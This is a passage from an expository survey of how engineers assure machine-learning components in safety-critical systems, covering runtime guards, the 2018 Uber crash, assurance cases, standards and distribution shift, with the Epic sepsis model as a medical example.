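These figures are for a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 metres a second covers another 4.3 metres before it stops, which raises the required gap to 12.3 metres. If someone steps off the kerb three metres ahead, a shuttle travelling at five metres a second cannot stop in time. The guard would have to slow it to about 2.8 metres a second beforehand, wherever a person might step out. Safety therefore depends on assumptions about people as well as brakes, and a guard designed for the worst that anyone on the pavement might do would make the shuttle travel very slowly through town.

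The condition also covers only collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier guards for driverless vehicles mainly check for immediate dangers such as these, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission. For example, a shuttle might pass every collision check and still run out of battery on a railway crossing.

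### Guards that need no learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a guard needs both a local model, which records what is around the vehicle and where, and a domain model, which describes how those things move. Engineers can usually write the domain model themselves, since it is largely physics. The local model is harder because it comes from perception.

A system is "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no learned components. One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace, or geofence. A conventional navigation system can measure its position, and a conventional guidance system can override the learned controller at the boundary. F3269-17, an industry practice for unmanned aircraft from the standards body ASTM International, endorses this approach. It allows a complex function that nobody can fully verify to fly the aircraft,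 provided an assured monitor can hand control to a recovery function. The monitor has to check whether the flight stays within its limits, but not whether the complex function's reasoning is sound.

The shuttle could have such a guard if its designers gave it an isolated track. But it could then no longer share the town's streets, and sharing them may have been the reason for building it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering changes of this kind early, when designers are still deciding how a system will operate.

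On a shared street, the guard has to locate people. If it relies on learned perception to do this, the shuttle is "unassuredly guarded", even if engineers have proved the guard's braking calculations correct. A compromise is a simple emergency brake with conventional sensors, like those in many cars, but forward collisions are only one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. They also report a more hopeful argument that a small set of simple guards might cover most accidents, because accidents have many causes but a vehicle has only a few possible last-second responses, mainly braking and swerving.

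### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system had interpreted her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
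|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

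The sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

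A verified guard that checked the SUV's planned movements against this picture of the road would not have helped in time. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the picture showed nothing in the SUV's path, so every plan to drive straight on would have passed. The system then planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary, and that plan would have passed too.

A guard with separate perception might have saved her. The SUV had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest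 in the result. But when the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided it or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

The remaining guard was the human operator, who spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when they are rare. Human supervision may therefore become less effective as a learned component improves.

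### The cost of false alarms

Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Its developers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. They had also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and ruled out hard braking when it could only soften a collision.

Police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 miles an hour. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Immediate full braking would have come close to preventing the collision, or at least made the impact much slower. The SUV covered almost 19 metres during the second of inaction.

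The developers' worry was still reasonable. Suppose the shuttle's guard checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it will brake hard for no reason about every 28 hours. If the primary controller endangers someone once in 10,000 hours, the guard will raise about 360 false alarms for each real one. Standing passengers may fall, and the operators will be tempted to make the guard less sensitive or turn it off. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove some false ones, but it would add 0.2 seconds to every real response, in which time a shuttle moving at five metres a second travels another metre.

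Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing the layered protection used in nuclear power stations. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a car, the primary system might misidentify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, and the emergency guard would then brake violently. A middle layer that treats any unknown object as an obstacle could change lanes early. This layer may use learned components because, if it fails, the emergency guard still prevents the collision, though with an unpleasant stop.

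They also suggest giving the vehicle several emergency guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar and hard braking might suit dense traffic, while longer-range cameras and slowing down might suit a motorway. Another part of the system would then have to recognise the conditions and choose the right guard, and engineers would have to assure that part too.

Monitors can also detect milder signs of trouble, which gives engineers a chance to correct a problem before it causes an accident. If a shuttle that is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does so, the design or the safety argument may be wrong. Engineers call such measures safety performance indicators.

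### Redundancy and correlated failures

When no assured guard is available, engineers can add a second learned detector with its own sensors and training data. Suppose each detector fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it must detect a person). If the failures are independent, both detectors fail on the same demand once in 100 million. But if the second also fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both fail once in 100,000 demands, which is a thousand times more often. Adding the second detector then reduces the shuttle's rate of missed detections only tenfold.

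Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in the 1980s why separate development does not make failures independent. In their model, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen team's product fails on demand x. Two teams that work independently both produce something that fails on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over demands and Var the variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard, so in practice the products fail together more often than that.

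Suppose one demand in 1,000 is hard, such as a person in dark clothes at night, and each detector has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Each detector then fails once in 10,000 demands, and two fail together once in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1), the same rate as in the case of the shared tenth. A third detector would lower the rate to one in a million, whereas independent failures would give one in a trillion.

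The joint failures in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of a program fit this model, and learned components have a similar weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some adversarial examples disrupt any image classifier, so training a different network may not protect against them. They also mention the 2023 accident in San Francisco in which another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise driverless taxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such a case. Several detectors could fail together in a scene that none of their developers had imagined. Hard cases also do not seem to become much rarer as engineers collect more of them.

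Choosing detectors with different weaknesses works better than simply building more of them. In an extension of the model by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, the joint failure rate of two different kinds of product is

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A camera has trouble in the dark, whereas lidar supplies its own light, so pairing them could make joint failures rarer than if the two failed independently. But heavy rain may affect both, and nobody can calculate the covariance from first principles.

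Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of learned perception systems are generally more reliable than the individual systems. They object to multiplying the systems' failure rates, because there is no feasible way to show that the failures are independent and no strong reason to believe that they are. Different detectors may also disagree about the road, causing more false alarms, and Uber's crash shows that merging their reports can introduce new errors.

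Multiplying the two probabilities is easier to defend when the guard is simple enough that it may have no faults. Suppose the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands and the engineers are 99 percent confident that the guard is free of faults. An accident requires the primary to fail and the guard to be faulty. Even if a faulty guard failed on the same demands as the primary, the probability of an accident on a given demand would be 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. This argument avoids the problem of hard demands, because a guard without faults handles those too. The engineers still have to ensure that their doubts about the two systems are independent, since one misunderstanding about how pedestrians behave could affect both. The argument does not apply to a learned guard that has missed people in testing, because that guard is known to have faults.

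### Outputs that are cheap to check

For some tasks, a guard can check the output itself, regardless of how the component produced it. Sha's example is sorting a list with a fast, unverified program. A verified wrapper lets the program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks that each adjacent pair is in order, which takes 999,999 comparisons for a million items. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort, a slow but verified program, sorts the list instead, using up to 500 billion comparisons. The final list is always correct, whether the unverified sorter is a program or a person.

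Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage, because a simple proof checker removes the need to trust the language model that wrote the proof. Engineers can use a similar method for plans, schedules and software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one process in which a language model translates informal requirements into a formal notation, a verification tool reports any errors, and the model tries again until the tool accepts the result.

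Passing the check shows only that the tool found no fault in what it could examine. If the model translates "stop for people" into a rule that applies only to people who are standing, the rule may be consistent and a program may provably obey it, but the shuttle could still run over someone who has fallen. A design may also be too original for the tool. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which an aerodynamic simulator may be unable to model.

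Once the guard knows where the obstacles are, it can easily check the shuttle's planned speed and path. Checking that no person is ahead is harder, because it requires independent knowledge of what is on the road. Engineers can make this easier by simplifying what the guard has to perceive. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a safety system that detects objects without distinguishing people from bicycles or cars, and keeps a generous space around each. Such a system would not have classified the woman in Tempe, so no change of classification would have led it to discard her earlier positions. Bloomfield and Rushby think its simplicity might make it more trustworthy, but find it hard to provide credible assurance that it would detect every object.

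## The view that the whole system needs a reviewed safety argument

The shuttle's engineers could add a guard that brakes for any object, but they would have to show that it detects the people the camera misses, that the brakes respond in time, and that the test scenes resembled the route. No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Testing cannot establish the lowest failure rates, proofs apply only to properties that engineers can define, and guards depend on perception of their own. Advocates of assurance cases therefore want engineers to combine the evidence in a written argument that other people can challenge.

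*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) limits a safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a shuttle travelling at five metres a second in a town centre would therefore not cover the same shuttle on a motorway.

### A short case for the shuttle's detector

An assurance case starts from a top claim, which engineers break down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test report, or on a stated assumption. An argument step explains why the smaller claims establish the larger one, and a side claim supports the step, often by stating that the smaller claims leave nothing out. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts.

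Suppose the top claim is that, in daylight, an error by the detector will not make the shuttle hit a person standing in its path. Four smaller claims support it:

1. The detector misses fewer than 0.04 percent of people standing at least eight metres ahead. The evidence is a test on 8,000 daytime scenes without a miss.
2. Those scenes resemble the route. The evidence is a record of the streets, weather and times of day they cover, and a second team's check of the labels.
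3. If the detector misses a person, a lidar guard detects an object there from at least eight metres away. The evidence is a series of trials on a closed track.
4. The shuttle stops within 7.3 metres of a signal from either. The evidence is a proof that the braking program responds within 0.2 seconds, together with brake tests on wet leaves.

The argument step is that either the detector or the guard will detect the person in time, and the shuttle will then stop. The side claim is that the detector's errors cannot cause such a collision in any other way. The engineers also assume that the shuttle never exceeds five metres a second.

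An earlier version of the case also covered the night, and relied on the test with 10 misses in 10,000 scenes. A reviewer objected that the misses might all be of one kind. The engineers found that all ten were people in dark clothes at night, so they restricted the shuttle to daylight. The 8,000 daytime scenes in the old test contained no misses, but the engineers had chosen the restriction after seeing those results, so they collected 8,000 new scenes and tested again, which answered the defeater.

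Another reviewer objects that some kind of person may be missing from both the training and the test scenes. The engineers can photograph people holding umbrellas once somebody mentions them, but not a kind of person nobody has thought of. They accept this defeater as a remaining risk because the guard does not have to recognise people. To justify this, they have to consider how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They know how bad a collision would be, but they have no measurement of its likelihood, because any group they could count would no longer be overlooked. The reviewer may reasonably refuse to accept the risk until the guard has been through many more trials.

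### Assurance 2.0 and unanswered doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter form of the method, Assurance 2.0. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a systematic search for defeaters and for deductive argument steps, in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. It allows weaker, inductive steps only if absolutely necessary.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how software tracks the effect of a doubt. The software marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. A doubt, called a defeater, makes the part it targets unsupported, and this spreads upwards to the top claim. When the reviewer first asked whether the shuttle's misses were all of one kind, the top claim would have become unsupported before anyone knew the answer. The case stays "open" until the engineers have refuted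 each defeater or accepted it as a remaining risk. If they confirm one that they cannot accept, they must change the argument or the system.

The software checks only whether the claims fit together. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes using a logic engine to automate more of the analysis, but people still have to judge whether the evidence is credible and the steps convincing. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, the bulb, switch and wiring of a newly installed electric light all work, but one defeater is that the light must also keep working, so the case needs further claims about its lifetime. The shuttle's case has the same gap, because its tests used a clean camera and lidar and none of its four claims concerns dirt or wear.

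Rushby argues in *Indefeasible Assurance* that this strictness is needed because a badly justified belief can be true by luck. Reliabilists ask for a reliable process, but Rushby requires people to be so confident in the justification that no new information would change their minds. Nobody can foresee all new information, so in practice he requires that they cannot imagine any that would change their minds. This gives engineers a reason to look for problems, which a good test record does not, but it also makes the result depend on what they can imagine. Uber's designers, for instance, had not allowed for jaywalkers.

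*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to the most capable AI models and considers which defeaters a team should investigate first. A team that finds a serious defeater early can act sooner, which may shorten people's exposure to harm.

### Eliminative induction

Assurance 2.0 draws on eliminative induction, in which a claim gains support as people rule out the reasons why it might be false. Francis Bacon proposed this in 1620 as a way to establish scientific theories. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, applied it to assurance cases and distinguished three kinds of defeater:

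- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim, such as a daytime photograph in which the detector misses a person.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the engineers may have tested an older version of the network.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but questions what follows from it. For example, the test may have included too few scenes in rain.

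If people have identified n doubts and removed i of them, their confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". In one example, Goodenough and colleagues examined the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They identified six doubts and removed four, so their confidence was 4|6. The remaining two doubts were whether the users in the trials were typical and whether the conditions of use were typical. 4|6 is not a fraction or the probability that the markings are unambiguous.

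In this approach, a successful test supports a claim only by removing a particular doubt. Testing the detector on another 10,000 ordinary daytime scenes would tighten the statistical bound on its miss rate, but wouldn't address the doubt about whether it misses people with umbrellas. Testing it on about 300 scenes of people with umbrellas, without a miss, would put its miss rate for them below 1 percent.

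Engineers can build a whole case by starting from the claim that the shuttle is unsafe and trying to refute every reason for believing it. Refuting the reasons D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ shows that the shuttle is safe only if the list is complete, meaning that the shuttle is unsafe exactly when at least one of them is true. Engineers may be able to defend such a list for a small mechanical device, but this is much harder for a learned component, because many rules fit the same examples and nobody can list the ways in which they differ. Goodenough and colleagues concede that people can go on raising doubts forever. In practice, people stop when they consider no further doubt credible, and they revise the case if they learn something new.

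### What AMLAS requires at each stage

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, sets out the work needed to build a safety case for a learned component. It mainly covers components whose supervised training ends before they enter service. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument.

| Stage | What the engineers must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | Identify people on or near a crossing from 50 metres away |
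| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable targets for performance and robustness, and validate them | Detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose |
| 3. Data | Define what data the targets need, collect them and check them | Take photographs at all times of day from the height of the vehicle's camera |
| 4. Learning | Justify the choice of model and test it on examples kept out of training | Collect more images in bright sunlight if errors are common there |
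| 5. Verification | Test or prove each requirement, independently of the developers | Include rare combinations, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car in the wrong lane |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the system, monitor the assumptions and plan for errors | Return control to a driver when the light is too poor |

The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, seen at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a real street varies in many more ways. AMLAS allows gaps, but the engineers must identify them and explain why the system is still safe.

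For the verification stage, a separate team collects data meant to make the component fail and withholds the data from the developers. Otherwise the developers might correct the component's errors on those particular images without fixing the wider weakness. Proofs also count as evidence, provided the engineers justify how they translated the safety requirement into a mathematical property.

At deployment, engineers have to predict the component's errors and show that the system can tolerate them. In one example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80 percent of images, and the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but they rarely are.

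AMLAS leaves some of the most difficult claims for others to support. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which a wider safety case must show. It requires evidence that the test environment represents the real one, but gives no detailed method for producing that evidence. It does not set an acceptable failure rate.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believed was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. The safety case was large even though SMIRK's intended operating conditions were deliberately minimal, because AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence. The team concluded that the evidence for the learned component was sufficient. They also reported that simulated images were a particularly weak source of negative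 examples, meaning scenes without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects somebody put into it, while a real street has many other things a detector might mistake for a person. SMIRK shows that engineers can complete such a case, but it does not show that the case would hold on a real road.

### What standards and regulators accept

For road vehicles, the standard closest to this view is UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists topics the case must address, including training data and changes after release. It sets no numerical threshold for passing. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements for the learned component, evidence about its data and testing, and an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It complements ISO 21448,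 which Borg and colleagues describe as covering hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a detector works as built but fails to recognise someone. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they apply to components trained by supervised or unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data). In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) outlines the evidence it expects about a learned component:

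- The component performs its intended function safely within a declared operating domain.
- The developers selected and labelled the data properly, and the data represent that domain.
- Performance generalises to new cases and withstands disturbances.
- The operator can detect changes in the data or a decline in performance after deployment.

The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the component. A software tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role must be workable.

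These rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to operations with no human present.

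EASA has also worked on individual certification projects. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages the agency's AI programme, said that an AI-based traffic-detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. EASA's September 2026 paper and Ryan's report do not mention such a certificate, but neither is intended to list approved products.

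The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International began work in 2019 on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, meant to give applicants an accepted way to show that the data, the trained model and the software running it meet their requirements. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes components that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning. Engineers can assure each version of a fixed component before release, but one that keeps learning would need continual assurance. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance. It predicts that manufacturers will begin with narrow applications that they can verify thoroughly.

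The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to an approved medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a program that outlines tumours might permit retraining on scans from new hospitals. It would have to specify the data, the test and the performance the new version must reach.

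The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For aircraft, the Act's requirements are applied through aviation law instead, and EASA presents its proposed rules as a response to the high-risk requirements.

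### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version experiment with Knight, has objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A 2006 accident supports her objection. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left about 40 percent of the hazards open.

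Supporters of assurance cases accept that the danger is real. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible defeater of a case. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers deliberately generate doubts and that reviewers raise their own. They also cite reports of successful eliminative arguments on real systems, including one by Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce. But that report describes practitioners' experience and does not compare the cases with others written differently.

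Recording defeaters helps only if somebody looks for them. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe treats every argument step as sound unless a person objects, so a finished case would count as closed whether nobody had questioned it or people had raised and refuted many objections. A regulator can tell these cases apart by reading the record of refuted defeaters, and should be suspicious if there are none. Independent reviewers are a better safeguard than self-criticism because they have less to lose if the case fails.

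### Measuring confidence in a case

Even an honest case does not show how much confidence it deserves. The count i|n depends on how people divide their doubts. If the keypad reviewers had split each of their two remaining doubts into five, their confidence would have changed from 4|6 to 4|14 without their learning anything. Goodenough and colleagues consider the total less interesting than the list of remaining doubts, since people can decide whether each one deserves more work.

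If an assurance case has 20 necessary steps and reviewers are 99 percent confident in each, the chance that every step is right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, assuming their doubts are independent. That result depends on the 99 percent figure, which is itself an opinion. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed techniques for calculating confidence in assurance cases and showed that the techniques can give implausible results.

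In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case from four perspectives rather than relying on a single number. They first check whether its logic is sound and use probabilities only for arguments that pass. They can then use the probabilities to identify the weakest steps and where more evidence would help most.

That reply is good for engineers who want to improve a case, but a regulator may need a number. Conservative Bayesian inference requires a prior probability that the shuttle has no dangerous faults, and the natural source for that prior is the assurance case. If the engineers used 82 percent, then even after a test without failures, the chance of a failure over a period ten times as long could be up to 13 percent. To bring this below 1 percent, they would need a prior of almost 99 percent. With 20 steps in the case, that requires about 99.9 percent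 confidence in each, including the step from the test scenes to the street.

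## Whether tested performance carries over to new conditions

The shuttle's test record, its calibration examples and the alarm thresholds of its monitors all come from past scenes. Engineers who rely on them assume that future scenes will be similar. Hume argued that any attempt to justify such an assumption from experience is circular, but the engineers' assumption concerns only particular streets or hospitals. Those who trust a track record or a calibrated probability think engineers can measure how closely new scenes resemble past ones and maintain that resemblance. Critics answer that any such check covers only the changes somebody thought to look for.

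### Three causes of distribution shift

The National Academies trace distribution shift to three causes. The first is a gap in the training data, as when a detector trained on clear photographs of stop signs is used in a dust storm. The second is simulation, which engineers often use for events too rare or dangerous to photograph. The simulated scenes differ from real ones in ways that may affect the network's output. The third is a change in how common the known cases are. Training tends to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones, so the error rate rises when the rare cases become common. The National Academies say this happens frequently when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one with very different patients, such as military veterans.

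Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong in 0.1 percent of scenes by day and 2 percent by night. If a share w of trips is at night, its overall error rate in percent is

0.1 × (1 − w) + 2 × w

If 10 percent of trips are at night, the detector's overall error rate is 0.29 percent. If half are at night, the rate more than triples to 1.05 percent, even though the detector's error rates by day and by night are unchanged.

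Engineers had measured the two rates separately, so they could have predicted this increase from the new timetable without any new photographs. The prediction fails if either rate changes. For example, the 2 percent may come from streets with working lamps. That rate could change when the lamps go out, and engineers can't predict from the timetable when that will happen.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

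Learning theorists have worked out how much worse a rule can become when conditions change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every rule h in a class,

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + D + λ

D is a distance between the old and new conditions. Two rules in the class may disagree more often in one set of conditions than in the other, and D is the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two conditions that any single rule in the class can achieve.

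The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of D, that rate of disagreement is at most D higher than it was in the old conditions.
3. In the old conditions, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement was at most the sum of their old error rates.

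Adding these up gives the old error of h, plus D, plus the two error rates of h*, which together make λ.

Engineers can estimate the distance D without knowing the correct output for any photograph. They mix photographs from the old and new routes and train a classifier to tell which route each came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, D is close to zero. Estimating λ does require correct outputs for photographs from the new route, because it involves calculating an error rate there.

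λ cannot be ignored even when D and the error rate on the old route are both zero. Suppose one scene in 100 on the shuttle's old route contains a bronze statue, and the detector has correctly learned to report "no person" there. The new route has no statues, but one scene in 100 contains a street performer who is painted bronze and stands still. The photographs from the two routes look the same, so D is zero and comparing them would reveal no change. The detector made no errors on the old route, but on the new one it misses every performer. Any rule must treat the bronze figures as either people or statues, so it will be wrong in 1 percent of scenes on one of the two routes. λ is therefore 1 percent, which equals the detector's error rate on the new route.

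Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in most practical cases. They note that when it is large, no rule works well in both the old and the new conditions, and training on the old data alone can't be expected to produce a good rule for the new ones. Their bound makes clear what engineers have to assume, but it is too loose to certify a safety-critical system. In the example of day and night trips, the share of night scenes rises from 10 to 50 percent, so D can be as large as 40 percentage points. The bound then allows an error rate of more than 40 percent, although the true rate is 1.05 percent. Estimating D from samples adds a further margin. With 100,000 photographs from each route, this margin is about 20 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, even for a very simple class of rules with a VC dimension (the usual measure of a class's flexibility) of 10.

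### What happens to stated uncertainty

A calibrated probability can go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose engineers calibrate the shuttle's detector on a road where one scene in 100 contains a person, then send the shuttle past a school where half the scenes do. The odds that a person is present rise from 1:99 to 1:1, so the engineers would need to multiply the odds for every stated probability by 99. When the detector reports a chance of one in 1,000, the true chance is about 9 percent. Under the assumptions used earlier, the shuttle would slow gently when it should brake hard.

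The coverage of conformal prediction sets also changes when scenes no longer come from the same source as the calibration examples. If the sets include the right answer in 92 percent of day scenes and 72 percent of night scenes, their coverage is 90 percent when a tenth of the scenes are at night, as in the calibration examples, but falls to 82 percent when half are.

If conditions change only in how often they occur, and engineers know by how much, they can restore both guarantees by giving more weight to calibration examples from the newly common conditions. They have no such remedy when the images themselves deteriorate. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on photographs with blur, noise and other damage, and found that every method's calibration worsened as the damage increased. More recently, Rabanser and Papernot found that abstention also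 works less well on corrupted photographs.

### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has some of the best measurements of this problem, because researchers can run one program in many hospitals and compare its warnings with what happened to the patients. The program they have studied most predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, built the first version from more than 400,000 hospital visits in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

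*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 7 percent involved sepsis. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations, of which about one in eight involved sepsis.

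Other hospitals obtained very different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined studies with 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but results varied between hospitals far more than chance could explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

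Different patients are only part of the explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition, so the correct labels changed along with the patients. λ covers that kind of change. The first version of the tool also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

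In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction program, which each hospital system can train further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all trained the program this way. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the program caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

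| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites. But a threshold chosen at one hospital can be badly wrong at another. Michigan would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would raise many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 at one site and 0.84 at another. This difference is the study's clearest evidence of shift, since the program and the definition of sepsis were the same at every site. The study can't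 show how much the local training helped, because no site used the new version without it.

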